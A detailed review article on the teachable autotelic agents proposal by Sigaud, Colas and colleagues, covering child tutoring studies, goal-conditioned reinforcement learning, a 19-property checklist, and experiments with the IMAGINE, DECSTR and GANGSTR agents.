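# Teachable autotelic agents: the proposal by Olivier Sigaud, Cédric Colas and co-authors

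## Child tutoring and self-directed learning machines before 2021

A teachable autotelic agent is a proposed kind of learning machine. It sets its own goals, much as a child at play does, and ordinary people can also teach it by talking to it, showing it things and reacting to what it does. "Autotelic" combines the Greek words for "self" and "goal". Sigaud, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2021) proposed such agents in *Towards Teachable Autonomous Agents*, a review and research agenda that draws on machine learning, robotics and developmental psychology.

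Six researchers at French institutions wrote the 2021 paper. Olivier Sigaud of Sorbonne Université is the first author. Cédric Colas, then at the research institute INRIA in Bordeaux, shares an equal-contribution credit with Hugo Caselles-Dupré, and the others are Ahmed Akakzia, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Mohamed Chetouani. Colas was also first author of the earlier work on IMAGINE, one of the agents that the paper presents as a first step. In September 2023 the same six researchers, listed in a different order, published a much revised version in *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems* as *Toward Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2023). "Autotelic" is narrower than the adjective it replaced in the title, for reasons given in the opening argument of the 2021 text.

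### Autonomy and usefulness

If people had to tell a machine what to do at every step, few would call it intelligent. Yet a machine that decided everything for itself, with no regard for its users' wishes or for ethics, would most likely be useless to them. To avoid both problems, Sigaud and colleagues turn to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, which ends by suggesting that one might educate a machine through something like "the normal teaching of a child". Children decide for themselves what to do with a box of blocks, but adults still influence them.

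Sigaud, Colas and their co-authors therefore weaken the demand for autonomy. Their agent must set its own goals and learn to reach them, but outside signals may affect which goals it sets. A user makes the agent useful by persuading it to pursue the user's goal instead of one it had chosen. The researchers accept that such an agent may be easy or hard to teach, depending on how its designers balance a tutor's wishes against its own, and they compare this to personality in children.

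### Goals and rewards, with three blocks

Take a robot arm and three blocks, red, green and blue, on a table. In reinforcement learning the arm finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each moment it observes a state *s* (the positions of the blocks and the gripper), takes an action *a* (a small movement) and receives a number *r*, the reward. A designer who wants the red block on the green one might write a reward of 1 for every moment it sits there and 0 for every other moment. The arm's policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning changes the policy so as to raise the expected value of

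*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The arm flails at first. Once it has put red on green a few times by luck, the movements that led there become more probable.

The finished policy can only put red on green. To get blue on red, the designer must write a new reward and train again. A goal-conditioned policy, π(*a* | *s*, *g*), removes part of this work by taking the desired arrangement *g* as a second input, and the reward then depends on whether the current state satisfies *g*. One policy can cover red on green, blue on red and a tower of all three, and what the arm learns about grasping for one goal helps with the others.

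Someone still has to choose *g*. An arm that chooses *g*, checks the result and rewards itself is an autotelic agent. Many such agents choose goals by some measure of progress. The arm would spend little time pushing two blocks together, which it can already do, or building the tower, which it always fails to do. It would spend a lot of time stacking two blocks, because its success rate on that task is changing.

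Sigaud and colleagues propose teachable autotelic agents because ordinary reinforcement learning lacks abilities that children have. Most reinforcement learning agents learn nothing unless a designer supplies a reward, and even then their behaviour settles at an optimum and stops developing. They also need enormous amounts of practice, and the field's best-known successes took the equivalent of centuries of human experience.

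Educational researchers distinguish three ways in which children learn, and the paper finds machine counterparts for two of them. In direct instruction, a tutor sets the child's learning goals step by step. The counterpart is interactive reinforcement learning, in which a person supplies feedback, demonstrations, advice or instructions, for example by showing a robot arm how to put a red block on a green one or by rewarding each good grasp. The person must keep supplying tasks for the learning to continue. In unassisted discovery, or free play, the child explores alone. A standard autotelic agent does the same, and may become very good at making arrangements that people don't want. In guided play, which the paper also calls assisted discovery, the child explores freely and a tutor steps in to make the exploration more fruitful, perhaps by putting a block within reach or wondering aloud whether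 a tower would stand. The paper identifies no machine counterpart to guided play and proposes the teachable autotelic agent to fill that gap.

### A wooden pyramid

The proposal relies on *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) for its picture of how people tutor when nobody has prescribed a method. In that study, a tutor helped 30 children aged three, four and five build a pyramid from wooden blocks that fit together only in particular ways. Fifteen elementary actions are enough to finish the pyramid, but the children took 40 on average with the tutor's help.

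The children first played freely with the blocks for a while. The tutor could then act on the blocks by handing one over, joining a pair as a partial demonstration or taking a pair apart. She could also speak, mostly to draw attention to an error by asking the child to compare two constructions, or to encourage more of what the child had just done. The paper later generalises these two routes into a task channel and a social channel. The study sorted her help into six functions. In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, the education writer Hendrick classes three of them as cognitive (simplifying the task, marking its critical features and demonstrating) and three as motivational (recruiting the child's interest, keeping the child on course and controlling frustration).

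The motivational half of tutoring interests Sigaud and colleagues because it makes sense only for a learner with goals of its own. A child may prefer to build something else, so the tutor has to persuade the child to build the pyramid and then keep the child working on it. A robot arm with a single built-in reward has no competing goal for a tutor to draw it away from.

Wood and colleagues saw "not a single instance of what might be called blind matching behaviour", in which a child replays the tutor's movements without grasping their purpose. The children imitated only acts that they could already perform fairly well. The tutor tended to show a tidied-up version of what the child had just attempted, hoping the child would copy the improvement. Sigaud and colleagues find it "tempting to conclude" that such a demonstration conveys an intermediate goal more than a way of reaching it. This interpretation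 counts against the standard machine method, which feeds the demonstrator's recorded movements into the learner's memory as though they were the learner's own.

The other observation is that children recognise a goal before they can reach it. The younger ones consistently failed to build the pyramid alone, but they took correct pairs apart less often than incorrect ones. In the block example's terms, they could already check whether a state satisfied *g* while their policy for producing *g* was still poor. The parallel with autotelic agents is fairly close, because they too can test for success before they have learned the skill to achieve it.

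The study is weak evidence about good teaching. It is descriptive and, as Hendrick notes, rests on observations of a single tutor. It did not record what the children signalled back to her, an omission the 2021 paper points out. It can show which kinds of help a skilled adult used, but not whether they worked better than other kinds.

### The evidence that guided play teaches better

The 2021 paper's abstract nevertheless says the educational sciences have shown that guided play leads to "better acquisition of skills" than either extreme. The text cites only one source for this, a 2018 article by Yu and colleagues. Skene and colleagues provided a firmer test in *Can guidance during play enhance children's learning and development in educational contexts?* (2022), which pooled 17 studies and expressed each difference as *g*, the gap between group averages in standard deviations (unrelated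 to the goal *g* above). Guided play beat direct instruction on early maths skills (0.24), knowledge of shapes (0.63) and switching between tasks (0.40), and it beat free play on spatial vocabulary (0.93). They found no difference on the other main outcomes.

So the premise holds for some outcomes, with effects from small to large, but the paper states it too generally. The outcomes that improved also differ from what a robot arm has to learn. Knowing the names of shapes is not a motor skill, and children who talk more about space after playing with an adult may simply have heard more spatial words. The claim that machines built for guided play will learn faster needs to be tested on machines, though this evidence is no reason to avoid building them.

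A related assumption, that tutors should give more help after a failure and less after a success, has held up less well. Two years after the pyramid study, Wood and two other colleagues compared this "contingent" teaching with three less responsive methods, using 32 children, eight to a group, and reported a huge advantage for it. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *What it takes to tutor*, with 285 three-year-olds and a preregistered plan. Their tutors followed the contingent rule 68.9% of the time, close to the original 70%, but the children they taught did no better on their own afterwards than children who had received only demonstrations, only verbal instruction or a mixture of the two. According to Hendrick, the other three groups scored much as they had in 1978, and only the original contingent group stands out, because its eight children made far more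 attempts than their modern counterparts. The old result would be explained if those eight children happened to be unusually keen.

The replication compared ways of teaching a task set by an adult, so it has no direct bearing on guided play. Its lead author, Nienke Smit, told Utrecht University in *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* that it does not show scaffolding, the usual name for such adjustable support, to be useless, and that the problem may be the timing and amount of help, which a simple rule cannot capture. Three-year-olds may also have trouble staying attentive to a tutor. Still, the teachable-agent proposal emphasizes tutors who track what the learner can do and adjust their help to it, and it is now much less certain than it seemed in 2021 that such tutoring helps children learn.

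### Robots that already mixed curiosity with teaching

The other premise, that machines had no counterpart to guided play, conflicts with earlier work by one of the paper's own authors. Between 2012 and 2014, Sao Mai Nguyen and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer built a family of robot learners under the name "socially guided intrinsic motivation". In 2008, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had already described a physical robot that learned both from its own exploration and from dialogue with a person, though its world had only a handful of distinct states and actions.

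Nguyen and Oudeyer, in *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, took on a messier problem. A simulated arm with six joints held a fishing rod and had to learn to drop the float at any chosen point on the water. Each movement depended on 25 numbers, and the flexible line made the result hard to predict. Left alone, the robot mostly picked its own target points. It divided the water into regions and favoured those where its competence, a score that rises as the float lands nearer the target, was changing fastest:

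interest = | (sum of competence over the older half of recent attempts) − (sum over the newer half) | ÷ (number of recent attempts)

Because of the absolute value, the robot returned to regions where it had started to get worse as well as to regions where it was improving. After every 30 movements, a teacher gave a demonstration. The robot added the spot where the teacher's float had landed to its possible goals, and briefly imitated the movement with small random variations. It then went back to choosing for itself, with the new experience in memory.

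Over 5,000 movements, this mixture did better on 358 test points than exploration or imitation alone, and its error was half that of random movement. A robot that only watched did worst. When the experimenters enlarged the range of possible targets 10,000-fold, putting nearly all of them out of reach, the robot exploring alone set goals throughout the range, while the taught robot kept to the part of the water it could reach. The human demonstrations worked slightly better than those of the best robot teacher, even though the learner could not reproduce them exactly, apparently because they all had a similar shape and were easier to generalise from. But the only human teacher was an author of the paper, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary users.

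A companion system removed the fixed timetable. *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018), a 2012 paper posted online in 2018, describes a simulated arm that learns to throw and place a ball. In each episode, the arm chooses what kind of result to work on and whether to explore alone, mimic a teacher's movement, or emulate the teacher by aiming for the same result with its own movements. If it uses a teacher, it also chooses which one, since one may be good at throwing and another at placing. It bases all these choices on how much progress each option has brought so far. The arm learned significantly more efficiently than robots restricted to a single strategy, and it picked teachers who suited the task. A related algorithm, demonstrated on air hockey in *Whom Will an Intrinsically Motivated Robot Learner Choose to Imitate from?*, also decides when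 to ask for help and whom to ask.

These robots can fairly be called autotelic and, in a limited way, teachable. The 2021 text cites the 2012 work only in passing, as an example of emulation. It also discusses CLIC, an autotelic agent from 2019 that chose which of another agent's goals to imitate based on its own current abilities. The revised version says that "standard" autotelic agents "are not teachable at all", a claim that depends heavily on "standard" excluding agents like these.

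The proposal goes beyond the fishing robot in several ways. Nguyen and Oudeyer's learners had no language, and their goals were points in a coordinate space that an engineer had defined. Sigaud and colleagues want goals that a person can put into words and that the agent can recombine into new ones. They also want the learner to distinguish a demonstration from ordinary activity and work out what the demonstrator meant by it. They raise the possibility of feedback on the agent's choice of goal, and say they know of no research on it.

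The 2021 paper lists as unsolved the question of how an agent should divide its attention between its own goals and a tutor's. The older robots had at least a partial answer, which was to pursue whichever goals they were currently learning more from. This rule is sensible for a learner, but it gives no weight to what the teacher wants. A robot that had learned all it could from its owner would have no further reason to take up the owner's goals, and the puzzle about usefulness would return.

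## The paper's review of teaching signals and its checklist, 2021 to 2023

The fishing robot's teacher could only demonstrate a cast. A parent helping a child with blocks also talks, points, nods, moves pieces within reach and watches what the child does next. In the 2021 version of their paper, Sigaud and colleagues reviewed these signals and asked what a machine with its own goals could do with each. In the 2023 version, they shortened the review and condensed it into a table that grades three classes of machine and three particular agents on 19 properties of children, tutors and tutoring.

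### An exchange in both directions

The researchers describe tutoring as an exchange in which tutor and learner each use a task channel and a social channel, which includes speech, feedback and gaze. When a child joins two blocks, looks up and asks "like this?", her action shows what she can do (the task channel), while her look and question show that she is unsure (the social channel). The tutor may respond through the social channel by shaking her head, or through the task channel by taking the blocks apart and joining them properly.

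In the published version, "transparency" means whatever the learner sends back. When the tutor is a computer program, the researchers count transparency over the task channel as present if the program reacts to the learner's behaviour. This lenient criterion affects some of the grades in their table.

### Demonstrations, observed behaviour and arranged scenes

An intentional demonstration shows a child what result the adult wants. Adults who are teaching also exaggerate their movements and look at the child, which marks the important moments and shows that the demonstration is meant for the child. Designers at the time mostly gave machines recorded demonstrations, which they either added to the learner's memory or used for behavioural cloning. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to output the expert's action in each recorded state, without trial and error.

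In the published version, Sigaud and colleagues object that both methods assume a learner with the expert's body and a perfect view of the expert's actions. A robot watching from across the table sees the hand from another angle, and its two-fingered gripper cannot repeat what five fingers do, a difficulty roboticists call the correspondence problem. The methods also leave out the goal. If a tutor lifts a red block around a blue one and sets it on a green one, a cloned policy may repeat the detour even after the blue block is gone. A learner that recognises the goal can find its own route, as the ball-throwing arm did when it emulated a teacher. One way for a machine to recognise the goal is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour.

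The objection about bodies has limits. An engineer can steer the robot's own arm by hand or by remote control, so that the recording captures the robot's own movements. The fishing robot also benefited from human casts that it could not reproduce exactly. The missing goal is the more serious fault, because a better recording does not supply it.

Children also learn from people who are not teaching them. Nobody points out the important moments, so the observer has to decide where one purposeful action ends and the next begins, and whether the result is worth having. CLIC addressed the last problem by considering its own abilities when choosing what to imitate. Recognising that one is being taught is a separate skill. Infants do it partly from eye contact and pointing, but the researchers graded interactive reinforcement learners as unable to do it at all.

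A tutor can also teach by arranging the scene, without demonstrating anything. If she clears the table and leaves two blocks that fit together, a child gets an easier problem and a hint about what to build. Machines got the easier problem but not the hint. IMAGINE is an agent that learns goals from sentences describing what it has just done. Its simulated tutor puts out the objects needed for its current goal, along with some distracting ones. This lets IMAGINE practise at a suitable difficulty, but the agent infers nothing from the objects' presence. The 2021 version leaves open how an agent could infer a goal from the way someone has arranged its surroundings.

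### Feedback, instructions and descriptions

Children learn from feedback how an attempt went and whether the adult approves. An ordinary interactive learner can treat "good" as a positive number and add it to its reward, but an autotelic agent has no outside reward to add it to. A tutor's disapproval also does not change whether the agent has achieved a goal such as putting a red block on a green one.

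Suppose the arm has just put the red block on the green one, which was its goal, and the tutor says "no". She may mean that it dropped the block too roughly. That complaint concerns the policy π(*a* | *s*, *g*), and the arm should change its movements but keep its goal. She may mean that the block is crooked and the job unfinished, which concerns the arm's test for success. Or she may never have wanted red on green, which concerns the probability *p*(*g*) with which the arm chooses that goal. In that case the arm should leave its movements alone. If it changed them instead, it would become worse at stacking, a skill the tutor may want later, and it might keep choosing the same goal.

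In the 2021 version, Sigaud and colleagues saw no critical difficulty in studying feedback on the choice of goal. This seems optimistic. An experimenter can easily give the agent a separate "wrong goal" button, but ordinary people use one word for all three complaints, and sometimes only a tone of voice. The researchers say it is still unsolved how an agent could learn whether a subtle remark or attitude is positive or negative. They also cite Thomaz and Breazeal's finding that untrained people do not teach in the way reinforcement learning is designed for.

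An instruction is easier to interpret because it names the goal. By 2021 many systems could follow instructions in simple language, but most of them set no goals of their own. DECSTR, an agent that describes block arrangements by relations such as "close" and "above", sets its own goals and can then connect them to sentences. Its designers trained the language part on a batch of examples after the agent had learned to move blocks. A child, by contrast, has to guess what an instruction means while still learning to carry it out, and the 2021 version identifies this as the harder problem. An agent with its own goals must also decide whether to follow an instruction.

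Descriptions avoid that decision. When a parent remarks "you've put the red one on top", the child gets words for a result she can aim for again, without being asked to do anything. IMAGINE uses such remarks in the same way. Each pairs a stretch of behaviour with a sentence, and from enough pairs the agent learns to judge whether a sentence is true of the current scene, so it can reward itself without further help. The tutor still has some influence, because she describes some events and not others. The published version defends using descriptions on the grounds that parents describe a great deal when they teach language, and do little that resembles the instruction-based training common in machine learning. But IMAGINE's sentences follow a few fixed patterns, and in its experiments the tutor never tried to get it to prefer one goal over another, whereas Wood, Bruner and Ross saw tutoring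 as consisting largely of such attempts.

### Gaze and the learner's replies

A child can find out which object an adult is talking about by following the adult's gaze. In 2017, Pierre Fournier and colleagues showed that a tutor could guide a machine through gaze alone. Their agent tended to look where the tutor looked and to act on whatever it was looking at, so the tutor could lead it to the intended result by looking at the right objects at the right times, with no added reward. But the agent had no representation of goals and could not have gone on to pursue the result for its own sake. The 2021 version reports no autotelic agent that followed gaze. Such an agent would also need to switch its gaze between the tutor's eyes, the demonstration and its own gripper, since it cannot watch all three at once.

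Feedback from the learner helps the tutor teach. Thomaz and Breazeal found that when a learning agent revealed more of its state, people gave it more useful rewards and it learned faster. In 2014, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues found that a robot's feedback changed the movements people used in their demonstrations, and that learning also improved. Sigaud and colleagues thought it would be "quite straightforward" to add such signals to autotelic agents. Choosing which signal to send is harder, because its usefulness depends on what the tutor does not yet know.

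### A question about two pairs of blocks

In the pyramid study, the tutor sometimes corrected a child by asking "isn't this pair different from that one?" The 2021 version uses this question to argue that a learner in such a conversation needs, among other things, mental models of both constructions and a way to compare them.

The learner first has to find the two pairs, probably by following the tutor's gaze or finger. It then has to compare them while ignoring irrelevant differences. The pairs lie in different places and may point in different directions, so their coordinates differ even if the child has built both correctly.

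Relations of the kind DECSTR uses avoid that problem, but they don't determine which block in one pair corresponds to which block in the other. Suppose the correct pair is blue on yellow, and the child's pair is green on red. For each pair, three yes-or-no values record whether the blocks are close, whether the first is above the second, and whether the second is above the first. If blue corresponds to green and yellow to red, both pairs are (1, 1, 0). If blue corresponds to red and yellow to green, the correct pair is (1, 1, 0) and the child's is (1, 0, 1), so the child has built it upside down. A child can work out the right matching from the shapes if, for instance, the blue and red blocks both have a peg.

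Even then, "yes, it's different" would be a correct but useless answer. The tutor has not said that anything is wrong or which pair is the good one. The learner has to work out why an adult who knows the task would mention this difference now, and conclude that it should change its own pair. Taking that pair apart is a new goal that serves the larger goal of building the pyramid, so the learner has to keep both in mind. In 2021, DECSTR pursued one whole arrangement at a time and had no such hierarchy of goals. Sigaud and colleagues described comparing models through abstract features as only an emerging topic in machine learning.

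### What tutor and learner believe about each other

Theory of mind is reasoning about what another person believes, wants and intends. A tutor uses it to model what the child knows and can do, and the child uses it to model what the tutor expects, including what the tutor thinks the child knows.

The published version draws here on work on inferential social learning, in which people interpret an action by asking what would have led someone to choose it. In symbols, a learner watching a demonstration *d* judges each possible goal *g* by

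P(*g* | *d*) ∝ P(*d* | *g*) × P(*g*)

where P(*d* | *g*) is the chance that a teacher with that goal would give that demonstration, and P(*g*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. Suppose the goal is either "red on green" or merely "red close to green", both equally likely, and that a stacked block also counts as close. A teacher who wants them close, and is not thinking about the learner, might set red beside green or on top of it with equal chance. A teacher who wants red on green has to stack. On seeing a stack, the learner gives "red on green" a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + ½), or two thirds.

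The teacher can also take the learner into account. If she wants the blocks close together, she will favour setting them side by side, because a stack would mislead the learner. If she chooses each demonstration in proportion to how strongly it would suggest the right goal, she stacks them only a quarter of the time. A learner who knows this can be more confident on seeing a stack, and the probability of "red on green" rises to 1 ÷ (1 + ¼), or four fifths. The movement is the same in both cases, so the gain comes entirely from what each partner assumes about the other. A demonstration chosen this way is called pedagogical, and a learner who reasons this way is called pragmatic.

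Some evidence suggests that people teach like this. In 2016, Mark Ho and colleagues built a Bayesian model of demonstrations and found that human instructors behaved much as it predicted. For machines, the 2021 version singles out a 2018 system by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues, which learned to predict other agents from their behaviour and could attribute some of their mistakes to false beliefs. A tutor needs this ability to see why a pupil keeps failing. A pupil could also use it to notice that the tutor has overestimated its abilities and send a signal to correct her. But Rabinowitz's system only observed other agents, without teaching them or being taught by them.

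Partners who interact regularly do not have to work all of this out each time, because they reuse patterns of exchange that the psychologist Jerome Bruner called pragmatic frames. An adult might point at an object, name it, wait for the child to repeat the word, and then correct or praise her. Once the child knows the pattern, she expects a name after the pointing and knows that she should then repeat it. In *Help Me Explore*, Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) proposed future agents that would learn to recognise such frames from context and so combine several kinds of guidance. In their experiment, a simulated teacher proposed goals to a block-stacking agent called GANGSTR, using a single pattern that the designers had fixed in advance.

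### The 19 properties

The table in the published version gathers all this into a checklist. It lists eleven properties of the learner, four of the tutor and four of the exchange. Here, "partly" stands for the table's "preliminary" grade, and a dash means "not applicable".

| Property | Interactive learners | Autotelic agents | Inferential social learners | IMAGINE | DECSTR | GANGSTR with Help Me Explore |
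|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner: autotelic learning** | | | | | | |
| Sets and pursues own goals | – | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Open-ended learning | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Learning from few attempts | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Hierarchical learning | no | partly | no | no | no | yes |
| **Learner: social awareness** | | | | | | |
| Sensitivity to social signals | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
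| Proficiency in language | partly | – | no | partly | partly | no |
| Recognising teaching signals | no | – | yes | no | no | no |
| Learning by observation | no | – | yes | no | no | no |
| **Learner: social inference** | | | | | | |
| Modelling the tutor | no | – | yes | no | no | yes |
| Internalization | no | – | no | no | no | yes |
| Pragmatic learning | no | – | yes | no | no | no |
| **Tutor** | | | | | | |
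| Regulating motivation | no | – | yes | no | no | yes |
| Managing the zone of proximal development | no | – | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Pedagogical demonstrations | no | – | yes | no | no | no |
| Modelling the learner | no | – | yes | no | no | yes |
| **Exchange** | | | | | | |
| Teaching over the social channel | yes | – | yes | partly | no | partly |
| Teaching over the task channel | yes | – | yes | no | no | no |
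| Learner's signals over the social channel | yes | – | yes | no | no | no |
| Learner's signals over the task channel | yes | – | yes | yes | no | yes |

Open-ended learning means continuing to new and harder problems without an end point. Internalization, an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, means turning guidance from others into something the learner can use alone. For example, parents talk children through a task, the children later talk themselves through it aloud, and in time they do so silently. The zone of proximal development, also Vygotsky's idea, covers the tasks that a learner can do only with help, and it changes as the learner improves.

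Interactive learners clearly pass on five properties, all of which involve taking part in an exchange with a teacher. Autotelic agents pass on three of the four properties in the first group, and the researchers don't grade them on the rest because these agents learn in isolation. Inferential social learners pass on 13 properties but fail on open-ended learning, learning from few attempts and hierarchy, because researchers in that field build fairly simple agents and concentrate on the interaction. Sigaud and colleagues conclude that a machine combining the strengths of the checklist's last four columns would lack only proficiency in language.

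### How much weight the grades can bear

The researchers graded by their own judgement and give no scoring rule or threshold between "partly" and "yes". *Teaching Predicate-based Autotelic Agents* (2022), a doctoral thesis by Akakzia, one of the paper's authors, reprints the table with the same grades. This makes a misprint less likely, but it is not an independent check.

Some of the table's grades also conflict with the paper's text. For example, the text describes GANGSTR with Help Me Explore as responding to teaching over the task channel, but the table has "no". The table is right, since Akakzia and colleagues say their simulated teacher proposes goals and "does not show the agent how to act".

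The "yes" for modelling the tutor is harder to defend. According to the discussion in the published version, GANGSTR and its teacher model each other, but in the experiment only the teacher modelled its partner, by keeping a list of the arrangements that GANGSTR had discovered. GANGSTR stored proposals that it had failed to carry out and practised them later, but it kept no record of what its teacher believed or wanted.

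IMAGINE gets "no" for internalization, although the researchers describe it as internalizing its tutor's language and goals, which it keeps using without the tutor. DECSTR gets "no" for sending signals over the task channel, although its simulated tutor describes what DECSTR does, which should be enough under the paper's definition. GANGSTR passes the checklist item on regulating motivation, although it adopts every goal its teacher proposes and so doesn't need to be recruited or encouraged.

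Changing these four grades would give GANGSTR nine passes instead of eleven, IMAGINE six instead of five, and DECSTR five instead of four. GANGSTR would still come first, but its lead over IMAGINE would shrink from six passes to three.

Comparing totals across the whole table is riskier, because the first three columns describe fields of research and the last three describe single agents. Sigaud and colleagues allow that not every interactive learner has all the abilities they credit to the class. The 13 passes for inferential social learners may therefore be spread across a dozen separate systems, and nobody had shown that one machine could have them all. The same caution applies to combining columns. Weighing every possible goal, as in the calculation above, is easy with two goals but harder with the roughly 70,000 arrangements that GANGSTR's five blocks allow.

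The choice of columns also affects the results. The fishing robot fits none of them, though it would earn "yes" both for setting its own goals and for learning over the task channel, which none of the three newer agents does. The four tutor properties describe the teacher rather than the machine, so GANGSTR could lose several passes if someone replaced its teaching program with a worse one.

The checklist's most surprising omission is a row for whether a person has ever taught the agent, since the proposal is about machines that ordinary people can teach. Computer programs taught all three of the newer agents. Akakzia follows the paper closely in this part of the thesis, but adds to its conclusion that work is still needed before human users can replace those programs.

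## Experiments with simulated teachers, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, members of the group behind the proposal ran four experiments in which an agent with its own goals also learned from a teacher. IMAGINE and DECSTR came before the 2021 paper. GANGSTR and a study of demonstrations followed in 2022. All the teachers were computer programs, which the researchers usually call social partners. A program can give thousands of lessons, and its designers can change one aspect of its behavior at a time to see what difference it makes.

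### New goals from old sentences

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, by Colas, Karch and colleagues, presented IMAGINE in 2020. The agent moves a hand around a flat simulated world that holds three objects at a time, from 32 types such as dogs, cactuses and sofas. It can go to a place, grasp an object, make an animal grow by bringing it food or water, or make a plant grow by bringing it water. A small grammar yields 256 achievable goals, such as "grasp red cat".

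After each episode, the social partner describes everything worthwhile that the agent has achieved, except for a set of sentences that the researchers kept for testing. The agent uses these descriptions as goals and to learn to judge whether a sentence is true. It also invents its own goals. If it has heard "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", which differ in only one word, it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", which the partner has never said.

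The agent's average success rate on the test sentences was 0.76 with invented goals and 0.51 without them. Its behaviour with plants shows why invented goals helped. The partner described animals growing but never plants growing, and at first the agent brought plants food and water equally often. Once it began setting itself the goal of growing plants, its judge rewarded it only for bringing water, and it gradually switched to water. The judge had generalised to plants better than the policy had, so the agent could use the judge to correct its behaviour.

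Only 45% of the invented goals were achievable ("grow red lamp" is not), yet the agent did as well as a version that received a perfect list. When the researchers lowered that share to 30%, the agent no longer did significantly better than one with no invented goals. The method therefore needs a language in which swapping words usually produces a sensible goal, which is easier to arrange in a small grammar than in English.

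The conference NeurIPS (2020) published both the paper and its four reviews. Two reviewers objected that 256 goals were very few, and one of them also thought the paper assumed too much of the social partner. Another reviewer asked for a real-life example in which a person would be available to describe what a machine had done but not to tell it whether it had reached its goal.

The paper also tests IMAGINE with a partner who is mostly absent. When the partner was present in a random tenth of episodes, IMAGINE did about as well on the test sentences as an agent that had a constant partner but didn't invent goals. It did better when the partner was present only for the first tenth of training. Colas and colleagues never tested a partner who gave wrong descriptions, and one reviewer asked why. Because people make mistakes, the assumption that descriptions are always correct was probably the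 most important one to relax.

### One instruction, many arrangements

IMAGINE's policy takes a sentence directly as its goal. In *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) put a layer of relations between blocks in between the sentence and the policy. Their agent, DECSTR, controls a simulated robot arm that moves three blocks, which have 35 physically possible arrangements.

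DECSTR sorts the arrangements it has found into five groups by when it discovered them. It picks a group with a probability proportional to

(1 − *C*) × |*LP*|

where *C* is its recent success rate on the group and *LP* is the change in that rate. If two groups are changing equally fast, one that it gets right half the time is five times as likely to be chosen as one that it gets right nine times in ten. The social partner helped during this stage by sometimes setting out a ready-made stack or putting a block in the gripper, and the agent did significantly worse without that help. With it, DECSTR mastered all 35 arrangements.

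The partner then described 5,000 of DECSTR's attempts, using 102 simple sentences such as "get red above green". A network learned from these examples to turn a sentence and a starting arrangement into a set of suitable goals. DECSTR can bring the red block close to the green one by pushing them together, building a pyramid or stacking all three blocks, and if one attempt fails it can try another arrangement. It carried out 89% of instructions on the first try and 99% within five. On average, it completed 14.9 random instructions in a row. A comparison agent modelled on IMAGINE managed 3.0, because it never learned to stack.

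These results support giving an agent goals that don't depend on wording. They provide less evidence about guided play, because the sentences came too late to influence which skills DECSTR practised.

### Help Me Explore, step by step

GANGSTR received its teacher's suggestions while it was still learning to move blocks. Thirty yes-or-no values describe the relations between its five blocks, which allows over a billion combinations, most of them physically impossible. Every episode starts with all the blocks unstacked on the table. The agent can't choose a goal it has never encountered, and random movements are very unlikely to produce a tower of four.

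GANGSTR keeps a map of the block arrangements it has discovered, with an estimated success rate for each single-block move between them. To judge a route, it multiplies the rates of the moves, so two moves that each succeed 90% of the time give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent uses the map to break a distant goal into steps, and without it the average success rate fell by more than 45%.

The teacher has a complete map, plus a list of what the agent has discovered. A lesson about towers goes as follows:

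1. The teacher finds a known arrangement that is one block move away from an unknown one. It might be a tower of three blocks with a yellow block beside it. The teacher proposes that tower.
2. If GANGSTR builds it, the teacher immediately proposes putting the yellow block on top, which would make a tower of four. If GANGSTR fails to build the tower of three, the lesson ends.
3. If GANGSTR completes the tower of four, that arrangement joins its map and can later lead to a tower of five. If it fails, it stores the pair of goals, three blocks and then four.
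4. In about half of its episodes alone, GANGSTR rehearses a stored pair, building the tower of three before it tries for four. In the others it picks any arrangement it has discovered.

Akakzia and colleagues varied the share of episodes that included a lesson and trained each version five times from different random starting points. They tested the agents on 11 classes of arrangement, including towers, pyramids and combinations of the two. All the taught agents beat the untaught one by more than 30% in average success rate. Lessons in one of every 500 episodes were enough for GANGSTR to master every class. No class has more than 120 arrangements, so the tests drew on less than 2% of the roughly 70,000 reachable ones, though the researchers conclude that GANGSTR mastered all possible arrangements.

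Without a teacher, the agent never found towers of four or five. It found some other difficult arrangements, such as two separate towers of two, but learned to build them reliably only when a teacher proposed a route.

Rehearsal explains how so few lessons could be enough. Agents that didn't store failed pairs struggled at 0.2%, but at 20% they still mastered the tests, though they took longer.

The researchers also checked whether a better way of choosing goals could replace the teacher. One alternative favoured goals on which the agent's success rate was changing, as many autotelic agents do, and the other favoured goals whose difficulty was uncertain. Neither matched the agent with 0.2% lessons. An agent that has mastered towers of three has no more progress to make on them, so it chooses other goals, even though it needs to start from a tower of three to discover a tower of four.

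### Whether a moderate amount of teaching is best

Sigaud and colleagues say in their review that a moderate rate of social episodes "works best". In the original experiment, agents given lessons in 5% or 20% of episodes learned faster than one given lessons in every episode. This is evidence for mixing lessons with independent practice, but it doesn't identify a best rate.

Akakzia's thesis reports a later version with a clearer peak. Average success was 0.75 with no lessons, 0.87 with lessons in 0.5% of episodes, 0.93 at 7%, 0.92 at 52% and 0.81 at 100%. But the teacher giving constant lessons chose from 12,666 arrangements, while the other teachers chose from 321 that led up to towers of five. The agent with constant lessons discovered 36% of the larger set, against about 20% for the best mixed agents. Its lower score may be due more to its different curriculum than to the frequency of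 its lessons.

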